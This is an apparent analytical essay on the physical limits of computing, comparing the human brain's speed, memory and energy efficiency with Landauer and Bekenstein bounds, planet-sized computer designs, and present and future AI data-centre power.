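Memory has a limit because a region of finite size and energy has only finitely many distinguishable states. The uncertainty principle prevents anyone from specifying the position and momentum of the contents with unlimited precision, so possibilities that differ too little count as one. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981 that a sphere of radius *R* with total energy *E*, including rest mass, can hold at most

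*I* = 2π*RE* / (*ħc* ln 2)

bits, where *ħ* is *h*/2π. For a mass *M* this comes to 2.6 × 10<sup>43</sup> × *MR* bits, with *M* in kilograms and *R* in metres. By Sandberg's calculation, a proton could hold no more than 44 bits and a hydrogen atom about four million. A kilogram in a one-litre sphere, which has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, could hold at most 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup>.

Bekenstein arrived at the bound through a thought experiment with black holes, but it relies only on quantum mechanics and special relativity, according to *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013). The bound has been hard to state precisely. Casini explains in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2008) that confining a quantum system to a region creates pairs of particles, which leaves its energy and entropy ill defined. He subtracted the contribution of empty space from both and proved a version of the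 bound for what remained. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) describes his version as widely accepted, though it does not perfectly capture Bekenstein's idea, and *A Bekenstein-type bound in QFT* (2024) reports that the original still lacks a complete, rigorous derivation.

These doubts have little bearing on computers. Black holes reach Bekenstein's bound, but Lloyd's calculation shows that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could store far less information than the bound allows.

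### One kilogram in one litre

Lloyd calls a one-kilogram computer that fills one litre and runs at the physical limits the "ultimate laptop". To find its memory, he asks how many states a kilogram's worth of energy can have in that space. He assumes that all the energy takes the form of light, which slightly underestimates the answer:

1. The energy of light in thermal equilibrium grows with the fourth power of its temperature. To hold 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, a litre of light must be at 587 million kelvin.
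2. Light with energy *E* at temperature *T* has entropy 4*E*/3*T*, which here is 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> joules per kelvin.
3. One bit corresponds to an entropy of *k* ln 2, so the laptop can store about 2.1 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits.

This memory of 2.1 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits is almost eleven orders of magnitude below Bekenstein's bound for the same litre. If 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second are shared among these bits, each can flip about 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> times a second.

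The laptop reaches these figures only by converting all its matter into energy, as much as a bomb of about 21 megatons releases. Lloyd compares the laptop's memory to a thermonuclear explosion and says that packaging problems alone make the limit unlikely to be reached. Sandberg estimates that the resulting light would press on the walls with 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> newtons per square metre, 180 million times the pressure at which diamond collapses.

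Lloyd also calculates what a kilogram of matter could do if it stayed solid. Most of its energy would then remain locked in its mass, where it couldn't contribute to speed. The kilogram contains about 10<sup>25</sup> atomic nuclei, and each could store one bit. The electrical forces in ordinary matter allow about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per bit per second, for a total of 10<sup>40</sup>. Sandberg derives the same switching rate from the strength of chemical bonds, which would break under the energy needed to switch faster. The solid machine would therefore have six orders of magnitude less memory than the exploding version and be nearly eleven orders of magnitude slower. It would still be about 25 orders of magnitude faster than an H100, so the case for a large gap doesn't depend on the exploding version.

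### What the laptop leaves out

Lloyd's figures do not cover how to build or program the machine. He assumes complete control over a kilogram of plasma, down to its exact quantum state. Almost any quantum system could in principle run any program if someone could control it well enough, but he leaves open whether this holds under such extreme conditions. A collision between heavy nuclei in an accelerator comes closer to those conditions than anything in a working computer. He estimates that the collision has time for about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits, and the only way to control what it computes is by setting up the nuclei beforehand.

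Errors are a more serious problem. Correcting one means erasing bits, which have to leave the machine as heat. At 587 million kelvin, the one-litre laptop can radiate about 7 × 10<sup>40</sup> bits a second, so at full speed it could correct only about one error per ten billion operations. Even then it would need 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, about as much as the Sun puts out, and would use up the energy equivalent of its own mass in under a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that such a machine would have to run well below its maximum speed.

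The solid kilogram has a milder form of the same problem. If it erased one bit per trillion operations at room temperature, the Landauer limit would still require it to release at least 29 million watts of heat. Reducing this to about three kilowatts, roughly what an electric kettle uses, would require fewer than one erasure in 10<sup>16</sup> operations. Heat would probably limit such a machine to far below its maximum speed.

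Input and output would also be slow. Reading the laptop's entire memory through a single channel at 10<sup>12</sup> bits a second would take around 50 times the age of the universe. Parallel channels would shorten this, but they would all have to pass through the laptop's surface, which has an area of only a few hundredths of a square metre.

### Signal delay

Nothing travels faster than light, so the parts of a computer cannot exchange signals instantly. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the ultimate laptop, and in that time each bit could flip about ten billion times. A calculation in which every step needs data from the far side would run at a tiny fraction of the machine's full speed.

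Sandberg measures signal delay by dividing the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time the system takes for one step. For a human brain, he uses a width of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres a second and a step of one millisecond, the timescale on which neurons work. The signal crosses in one millisecond, so the ratio is about 1. A microprocessor of 1999 had a ratio between 0.001 and 0.01, so signals between its parts caused little delay.

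The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second and light at 3 × 10<sup>8</sup>, three million times faster. A machine that used light could therefore be three million times wider than a brain and have the same crossing time:

0.1 m × 3,000,000 = 300 km.

A machine can use the same advantage for speed instead of size. If its steps are ten thousand times shorter than the brain's, its width must shrink from 300 kilometres to 30 metres to keep the ratio at 1. At a million times the brain's speed, it must be 30 centimetres wide.

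Sandberg gives a much larger figure for a mind that runs at human speed, up to 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the width of the Earth. He reasons that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, and light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second. The smaller figure applies if distant parts have to exchange signals at every step, and the larger one if they only have to agree on the outcome. On either figure, a faster mind has to be smaller. A mind ten thousand times faster than a human could be up to three kilometres wide on the larger one. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the limit for a machine mind.

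Memory also takes up space. Jordan points out that if bits have a maximum density, the average distance between two of them grows with the cube root of their number. A thousandfold increase in memory therefore makes a signal between two bits take ten times as long on average.

Compressing a machine shortens its signal delays but reduces its memory. In the extreme case, a kilogram compressed into a black hole would have a radius of about 10<sup>-27</sup> metres and hold 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits. Lloyd finds that a signal could travel around it in about the time a bit takes to flip. The black hole would evaporate after roughly 10<sup>-19</sup> seconds, and no known technology could make one. Physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they don't yet have, to determine whether anyone could read the computation's result from the radiation.

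### Planet-sized computers

Sandberg designed three very large computers to see how far the tradeoff between size and delay can go. Zeus is a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and nearly twice the mass of the Earth. Uranos is a swarm of structures that orbit a Sun-like star at the Earth's distance and run on its light. Chronos is a sphere of quark matter, 100 kilometres in radius, in which each step takes about as long as a nuclear reaction.

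| | Time for one step | Typical time for a signal to cross | Steps per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10<sup>-3</sup> s | 10<sup>-3</sup> s | 1 |
| Zeus | 10<sup>-12</sup> s | 0.04 s | 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Uranos | 10<sup>-12</sup> s | 660 s | 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Chronos | 10<sup>-24</sup> s | 3 × 10<sup>-4</sup> s | 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

If each machine were slowed down until one step lasted a millisecond, as in a brain, a message would take about 15 months to cross Zeus and 21,000 years to cross Uranos. Chronos has the worst ratio, even though it is by far the smallest of the three, because its steps are so short. It is also the least plausible, because a non-rotating body of its mass would be a black hole about 740,000 kilometres in radius, and Sandberg relies on extreme rotation to keep it from collapsing.

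Gravity limits the size of Zeus, because the pressure at its centre would crush diamond if its radius exceeded about 9,760 kilometres. A ball of half the density could be twice as wide and have four times the mass, but signals would take twice as long to cross it.

Connecting the parts also takes up most of the space. Zeus consists of processors 0.3 millimetres wide, small enough for light to cross in one step. Each has about a hundred links. Only one link in a hundred goes to a distant processor, but these long links take up about 2,200 times the volume of the processors. Sandberg therefore puts the processors in a shell 1,350 metres thick and fills the interior with connections. Connections would take up an even greater share of a larger ball of the same design, because the links would be longer as well as more numerous.

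The parts of Zeus could exchange signals across the whole machine about 25 times a second. If a thought involving the entire machine needed only a few exchanges, Zeus as a whole might think about as fast as a person, even though each of its processors would take a trillion steps a second. Uranos as a whole would be thousands of times slower than a person. To work faster, either machine would have to do most of its processing within regions that rarely exchange signals, which would make it more like a society than a single mind.

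Sandberg suggests a middle course, based on how the brain handles its own delays. Fast, low-level systems carry out most perception and action, and slower, higher-level ones regulate them. People still experience themselves as a single mind, and often believe they consciously started actions that began several hundred milliseconds before they became aware of them. He conjectures that a much larger mind could stay unified in the same way, with more levels and a very slow one at the top. This would work for tasks that can be divided into parts. A long proof in which every line depends on the one before would go fastest in one small region, and distant regions would contribute little.

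A small region can hold a lot of memory. Sandberg cites a nanotechnology estimate that molecular storage could hold about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per cubic centimetre. At that density, one of Zeus's processors could hold about 10<sup>17</sup> bits, and a 30-centimetre cube, the size allowed for a million-fold speedup, could hold about 10<sup>26</sup>. Cooling such a cube would be much harder than fitting in the memory. Sandberg calculates that a cubic centimetre holding only 10<sup>12</sup> bits, and erasing each one 10<sup>15</sup> times a second, would release 2.8 million watts and vaporise.

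## How close the human brain is to the limits

The human brain is far slower than physics allows. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while the atoms of a solid could switch about 10<sup>15</sup> times a second. The brain's energy efficiency is harder to judge, because it depends on how much computing the brain does with its power supply of about 20 watts. Neuroscientists cannot yet reliably measure how a neuron in a behaving animal turns its inputs into outputs, so they have to estimate the amount of computing indirectly.

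### Four estimates of the brain's computing

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, examined four ways to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, given the right software. He wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

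Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of modelling the signals between neurons:

1. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another.
2. An average neuron fires somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second. Between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> signals therefore arrive at synapses every second.
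3. Calculating the effect of one arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.
4. Calculating whether a neuron fires takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each neuron, which gives the same range.

Learning changes the strength of synapses. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for this each time a signal arrives at a synapse, which keeps the total within the same range, but he regards this as one of his largest uncertainties. He expects the brain's slower and less precisely targeted signals, such as hormone-like chemicals that spread through groups of cells, to add little to the total.

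The range could be too low. If a model had to update every synapse each millisecond, rather than only when a signal arrives, it would need at least 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. Scaling up from one neural network that imitates a single neuron in great detail gives about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure stronger, and illustrates them by applying the method to a chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> transistors and a clock that ticks 10<sup>9</sup> times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10<sup>14</sup>, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. An estimate for the brain could also be too high if large groups of neurons together represent a single quantity.

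The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose work a computer can already imitate, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's detection of edges and motion takes 10<sup>9</sup> calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, weight or energy use, which gives a whole-brain estimate of 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and scaling up from neural networks trained to predict its output suggests 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>. A similar calculation from image-recognition software and the visual cortex gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, but Carlsmith calls some of the numbers behind it "very made-up".

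The communication method compares how much information brains and computers move. By one loose estimate, the brain is no better at this than a V100, which would suggest 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s or less. Another estimate, by AI Impacts, gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either. Like the mechanistic method, the second estimate counts signals arriving at synapses, so its overlap with the mechanistic range is weaker confirmation than it appears.

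The limit method is to calculate how many FLOP/s a computer could perform on the brain's power supply if erasing each bit took only the Landauer minimum of energy. The result is about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> if each FLOP erases one bit, 10<sup>21</sup> for 8-bit operations, and 10<sup>19</sup> with present designs for multiplying circuits. These would be upper limits on the brain's computing if it worked like an ordinary computer. Carlsmith doesn't consider them conclusive, because a brain needn't perform anything like a FLOP.

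He concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s below 10%. He reports no consensus among experts, and warns that those he spoke to may have favored low estimates.

### A lifetime of computing

A billion seconds is about 32 years. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a brain's computing over that time comes to

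10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> s = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP,

or between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> across the mechanistic range. An H100 also performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, at 16-bit precision, so it would need the same 32 years. Ten thousand of them at full speed would need about 28 hours.

The 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is the computation needed to run an adult's worth of brain activity on software that already exists. A machine that had to learn everything from scratch might need much more. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero trained on about five million games of Go, more than a person could play in many lifetimes. A human child also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, and the estimate doesn't include whatever computation that took.

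### Six orders of magnitude

We can calculate how far the brain is from the Landauer limit using Carlsmith's central figure. At body temperature (310 K), erasing a bit releases at least 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules.

1. Twenty watts would pay for 20 / (3 × 10<sup>-21</sup>), or about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second.
2. At 10 erasures per FLOP, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s needs 10<sup>16</sup> erasures a second.
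3. The ratio is about 700,000, or nearly six orders of magnitude.

A computer at the limit could therefore do the brain's computation on 30 millionths of a watt. Across Carlsmith's range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, the gap between the brain's power use and the limit falls from about eight orders of magnitude to four. With present multiplier designs, which erase several hundred bits per operation, the central estimate of the gap would shrink to four orders of magnitude.

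By the same central estimate, the brain performs 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule, about five times as many as a current chip does at 8-bit precision. If anyone could build a machine that operated near the Landauer limit, it would perform far more computation per joule than either.

### The case that the brain is already efficient

Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argues that most of this gap is not real. He concludes that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the energy limit for a machine of its size, and within a few orders of magnitude of the limit for a machine of any size. In his view, the Landauer limit leaves out the energy a working brain needs for precise synapses and long wires.

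He measures energy in electronvolts (eV), the energy an electron gains when it crosses one volt, or 1.6 × 10<sup>-19</sup> joules. The Landauer limit at body temperature is just under 0.02 eV. His calculation for synapses runs as follows:

1. A synapse in effect multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength. It is an analogue device, so it represents a quantity by how many charged particles move.
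2. Random motion blurs that number. At the brain's low voltages, *N* particles give a precision of about half of log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. Eight bits need 2<sup>16</sup>, or about 65,000 particles, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000.
3. At a little under 0.1 eV per particle, one multiplication takes about 6,000 eV.
4. The brain performs 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> of these a second, so synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

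To estimate the minimum power for the brain's wiring, Cannell treats a nerve fibre as a row of segments one nanometre long, each passing the bit to the next. Reliable transmission takes about 1 eV per segment. The brain has roughly a billion metres of fibre carrying about 10 bits a second, so the wiring needs another watt. He puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, so the two minimums together would account for a tenth to a fifth of it.

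Most of the difference between his conclusion and the six orders of magnitude comes from the 6,000 eV figure. It is about 320,000 times the Landauer limit, whereas the earlier comparison was based on 10 erasures for the same operation, a difference of four and a half orders of magnitude. The rest is the difference between the one watt he allows for synapses at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and the 20 watts the whole brain uses.

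### Which limit the brain is near

A pseudonymous writer, DaemonicSigil, objected in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that physics does not require analogue multiplication. The minimum energy needed to multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally is below 0.32 eV, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. A bit needs a high energy barrier to be reliable, but a machine can recover most of that energy, as Jun and colleagues did in their experiment. Moving a bit need not use any energy, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using any.

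Cannell answered in the comments that he meant conventional computers, which dissipate the whole barrier energy each time they erase a bit, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. Reversible machines might do better, but he doubted that they would ever be practical at room temperature and said that almost nobody was working on them. Vaire has since tested a small one, but it saves too little energy to change the comparison.

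Even for conventional machines, Cannell's figure depends heavily on how precise a synapse has to be, because each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of particles required. He cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. By his formula, 5 bits take about 1,000 particles, 1/64 as many as 8 bits. He replies that learning requires 5 to 8 bits, and that the most precise synapses dominate the average energy. Both may be true, but the minimum he derives could easily be off by a factor of ten or more.

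In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been impressed by Jake Cannell's essay on brain efficiency, offered a prize for checking it. In the thread, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one participant pointed out that about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry a single signal across a synapse. The cell then has to pump them back, along with thousands of ions, and each step is irreversible. The participant questioned how such a system could be within three orders of magnitude of the physical limit.

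Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than pass on a yes or no. It stores a strength, multiplies incoming signals by it and adjusts it with experience. A digital circuit that did all this would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more. This is a good reason to expect a synapse to use more than a few electronvolts. It doesn't show that thinking requires so many precise synapses, or that a machine would have to copy what each one does.

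Jacob Cannell's account of the wiring has held up less well. Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, attributes the energy wasted in chip wires to the voltage that transistors need, rather than to a physical minimum. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to carry a signal down a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both. Because the loss grows with the square of the voltage, it is about a million times higher than necessary.

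In principle, engineers could avoid this with tiny converters that raise the voltage just before each transistor, or with mechanical switches that respond to lower voltages. Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, considers these approaches sound but very hard to manufacture at scale, and doesn't expect them soon. He also rejects treating a wire as a row of separate bits. If the voltage at one end of a short wire rises gradually, it rises along the whole wire at practically the same time, so there is no chain of copies that would each use energy.

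Another participant found an exception to Cannell's rule. A 100-metre coaxial cable carrying a one-watt signal loses 906 milliwatts as heat and could in theory transmit 160 billion bits a second. That is about 6 × 10<sup>-17</sup> joules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of the 10<sup>-14</sup> that Cannell gives as the low end for wires. The cable shows that the rule is not a general law, but it is far too thick to wire a brain or a chip, so it doesn't show how to build a compact machine that beats the rule.

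The organiser gave prizes to four critics, including Byrnes and DaemonicSigil. He wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that he was a layman, that he had become "much more skeptical" of Cannell's view, and that he now thought the wire model was probably invalid. He still found many of the essay's points about design tradeoffs sensible.

A comment under *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* raises a problem for both sides. Carlsmith estimated how much computation it would take to model the brain, which may differ greatly from how much the brain does. A participant in the prize thread had made the same point using the example of a container of gas. Simulating the particles might take 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, but nobody would say that the gas performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. The six orders of magnitude are best read as a statement about how little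 power a machine could in principle use to do what a brain does.

Cannell's argument is strongest when he compares the brain with ordinary electronics. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for present chip technology is 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per joule at 8 bits, only about 24 times the brain's 5 × 10<sup>13</sup>. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, it is four times more efficient than that limit. So the brain may well be close to the efficiency limit of conventional engineering, though still far from the thermodynamic limit.

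### If Cannell is right about energy

Even if no practical machine ever uses less energy than a brain for the same work, a machine could still use far more energy in total. A data centre isn't limited, as the brain's evolution was, by how much food an animal could find. One participant in the *$250 prize* thread noted that a machine that needed a thousand times the brain's power to match a human would still cost less in electricity than the local minimum wage. At ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, its 20 kilowatts would cost two dollars an hour.

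Energy would matter more for how many such machines could run. Cannell replied that the world produces less than 5 terawatts, enough for 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each. He also said that chips would run out long before power did.

The same participant also imagined larger brains grown in vats, with better cooling than blood can provide and no need for a body to carry them. Each could be much larger than a human brain and just as efficient. Nobody knows how much more capable such a brain would be, but energy per operation would not prevent anyone from building one.

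Even if the brain is close to the limit of energy efficiency, a faster mind would still be possible. Cannell estimates that an artificial brain running at the brain's own rate of up to 1,000 steps a second would use 10 watts, and that its power would rise in proportion to its speed, so each thought would take the same energy. At ten thousand times the speed it would use 100 kilowatts. By the stricter of Sandberg's two figures for signal delay, it could be up to 30 metres wide, which leaves plenty of room for cooling. At a million times the speed it would use 10 megawatts and have to fit within 30 centimetres, and removing the heat would be a serious problem.

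Cannell concedes that his case for the efficiency of the brain's software is weaker than his case for its hardware. His main evidence is that artificial networks trained on images develop features like those in the visual cortex, which suggests that both have found good solutions. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve vision. He accepts that there is a strong case that the brain is inefficient at recent tasks, such as multiplying large numbers. A person may need a minute to multiply two long numbers, even though modelling their brain would take 10<sup>15</sup> multiplications and additions a second. Even perfectly efficient synapses wouldn't help much if most of their activity contributed nothing to the answer.

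### A thousand switches per spike

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument for a large gap on serial speed, which doesn't depend on energy per operation. They get their ten-thousand-fold speedup by dividing the ten-million-fold difference in switching rate between transistors and neurons by a thousand, the number of transistor switches in a row for each spike (a single firing of a neuron). The thousand comes from a hypothetical example in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, in which a spike's strength changes along its path under 999 separate influences, each of which depends on the one before.

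The allowance doesn't cover calculating whether a neuron fires, but a rough count suggests that a simple version of this calculation would fit. Carlsmith's figures imply 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. A circuit can add 10,000 inputs in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 14 rounds. If each round takes about ten switches in a row, the sum takes about 140. Multiplying the inputs by their synaptic strengths beforehand and comparing the total with a threshold afterwards might take a few dozen more.

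A more detailed model of a neuron could exceed the allowance many times over. The top of Carlsmith's range is 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10,000 FLOP in the hundredth of a second between two spikes of a fast-firing neuron. In the worst case, these operations would all have to run one after another. At about 50 switches per FLOP, that would take 500,000 switches in a row, and the machine would be only 20 times faster than the brain. The real speedup would probably be higher, since much of the work within a neuron can be done in parallel. A speedup of 10,000 times is therefore plausible if simple models of neurons are good enough, but it is not the cautious lower estimate that the supplement presents it as.

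Serial depth also doesn't measure how much hardware the machine needs. In the supplement, the hypothetical machine has permanent circuits for all the rules by which neurons influence one another. At a thousand transistors per synapse, even 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would take 10<sup>17</sup> transistors, the number in more than a million H100s. Such a machine also could not learn, as the supplement notes, because its rules would be fixed.

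The alternative is to keep the synaptic strengths in memory and fetch them when needed, as present computers do. This makes the machine smaller and allows it to learn, but moving the data takes a lot of energy. Cannell calculates that reading 10<sup>15</sup> bits from memory three centimetres away uses 3,000 joules. A mind running at human speed would do this 100 times a second, which would take 300 kilowatts. At ten thousand times human speed it would take 3 gigawatts, the output of about three large nuclear reactors. Fetching only the strengths of synapses that receive a signal would reduce the power needed by a factor of a hundred or more, because most neurons are silent most of the time.

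Brains don't have to fetch connection strengths from a separate memory, because each synapse stores its own. A very fast artificial mind would probably need chips that do something similar. Present chips can run many copies of a mind at once more easily than they can run one copy very fast, because they can fetch each strength once and use it for all the copies. Cannell estimates that about a thousand graphics chips from 2021 would have enough memory for one brain-sized network. They could run a thousand copies of it at human speed, but not one copy a thousand times faster.

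Cannell also thinks the brain uses close to the smallest possible number of steps. People recognise what they see in a tenth of a second to a second, and each step takes about a hundredth of a second, so recognition takes between a dozen and a hundred steps. He concludes that no superintelligence could think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware. This is compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because they have in mind an artificial brain on fast hardware.

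But using the fewest steps is not always an advantage. Neurons are too slow for the brain to use methods that need thousands of steps in a row, even when those methods would take less work overall. A machine could use these methods as well as ones with few steps. Carlsmith lists the slowness and unreliability of neurons among the constraints that evolution faced but human designers don't face.

### Brain, chip and bound

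Limits on single components are easier to compare than limits on whole minds. In the table below, the brain's energy figure assumes 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and its memory figure is from Cannell, who assumes about 5 bits in each of 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. The chip figures are for an H100, except those for energy, which are for the more efficient chips Davidson and colleagues describe. The bounds on speed and memory are Lloyd's, for a kilogram of matter that stays solid.

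| | Human brain | Present machine | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (8-bit FLOP per joule) | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> at 10 erasures per FLOP; higher if reversible |
| Speed (steps per second, one component) | 10<sup>2</sup> to 10<sup>3</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Size | 1 to 1.5 litres | A chip to a large building | A diamond ball about 9,760 km in radius, set by gravity |
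| Memory (bits) | 10<sup>15</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> per chip | 10<sup>25</sup> per kilogram |
| Communication (fastest signal, metres per second) | 100 | About 1.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> |

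## How much computing a planet or a star could power

A brain runs on about 20 watts, but a machine can draw on a power station, or in principle on a star. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, enough to power about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> brains. A machine using all of that power could do about 25 orders of magnitude more computation than one brain, even at the brain's efficiency. Raising its efficiency to the Landauer limit would add only about six more orders of magnitude.

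### Present data centres

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures to estimate how much electricity the computing hardware at each site can draw. In September 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at 946 megawatts, about as much power as 47 million human brains use. By November the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, or 52 million brains. The largest planned site, in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

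These figures are capacities, and a site doesn't always run at full power. They also leave out cooling. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Colossus 2 still leads in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia as having 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. *AI data centers updates* puts Horinger at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, so Colossus 2 must have the equivalent of about 1.2 million. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 does about as much arithmetic as a brain. Colossus 2 can therefore do about as much arithmetic as 1.2 million brains, with a power supply that could run 47 million. That is roughly 800 watts for the arithmetic of one brain.

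The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The power available sets a limit on how long that can continue:

| Power supply | Watts | Number of 20-watt brains |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, November 2026 | 1.0 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 52 million |
| World electricity generation, average | About 3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 175 billion |
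| All sunlight that strikes the Earth | 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

### Forethought's estimate

In a note for Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate how far effective compute could grow before reaching what they call effective physical limits. They set aside human constraints such as regulation, and accept that progress could slow long before any physical limit. They describe the note as rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

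| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| Better chips, up to the Landauer limit | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, powered from the Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, powered by the whole Sun | 9 | 32 |

The software figure is the midpoint of a range from 9 to 15. A companion paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), gives 13 in the summary but 12 in the main text. The chip figure is the gap between present chips and the Landauer limit, about six and a half orders of magnitude, rounded down.

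The software figure has two parts:

1. A person learns on about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the brain's computing over some 30 years. The note assumes that GPT-6 would take 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP to train, by extrapolating the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of its computations were as useful as one in a brain, software could improve by five orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as a person.
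2. Software could then become more efficient than a brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, their learning material could be much better, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. The note allows 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for this.

The second part comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). In an online discussion of the paper, Davidson said he had asked various people how efficiency could improve beyond the brain's level and how large they guessed the gains would be. Reviewers then checked the results. He called the estimates of the limits "especially speculative" and one component, an allowance for improvements nobody had listed, "especially ungrounded".

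Landauer's argument gives a minimum for the heat released by erasing a bit, but no known law of physics sets a minimum for the computing needed to learn a subject. The note's term "physical limits" therefore fits chips and energy much better than software. The gap of five orders of magnitude could also be anywhere from three to seven, because Carlsmith's mechanistic range extends two orders of magnitude either side of the note's figure for the brain.

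The assumption about GPT-6 now looks wrong as well. OpenAI released a model of that name in September 2026. At full speed, Colossus 2 would need about 2.6 years to perform 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP at 16-bit precision. Davidson and colleagues put the time to train a new leading model at about three months, in which Colossus 2 could perform at most 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Training could use several sites or less precise numbers, but GPT-6 probably took well under 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. If the first model to match the best humans also takes less, software has less room to improve before it reaches the brain's efficiency.

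The energy estimate starts from electricity use:

1. Data centres used 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10% to 20% of that. AI chips therefore used 0.1% to 0.3% of the total.
2. That share could grow a hundredfold, to between 10% and 30%.
3. Solar power on the Earth could multiply the economy's energy supply by about 3,000.
4. Together, these factors come to 300,000, about five and a half orders of magnitude, which the note rounds down to five.
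5. Capturing the Sun's whole output would add another factor of a billion.

Multiplying the world's electricity generation by 3,000 would bring it to about 10<sup>16</sup> watts. Producing that much power would require covering more than half of the Earth's surface, oceans included, with solar panels that convert a fifth of the light they receive. The factor of a billion is sound, since the Sun emits 2.2 billion times as much light as strikes the Earth.

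The starting share is out of date. It implied that AI chips used 3.5 to 10 gigawatts worldwide, but the three largest sites on Epoch's list alone now have a combined capacity of 2.8 gigawatts. The upper limit is unchanged, so each tenfold increase in AI's power use leaves one less order of magnitude for further growth.

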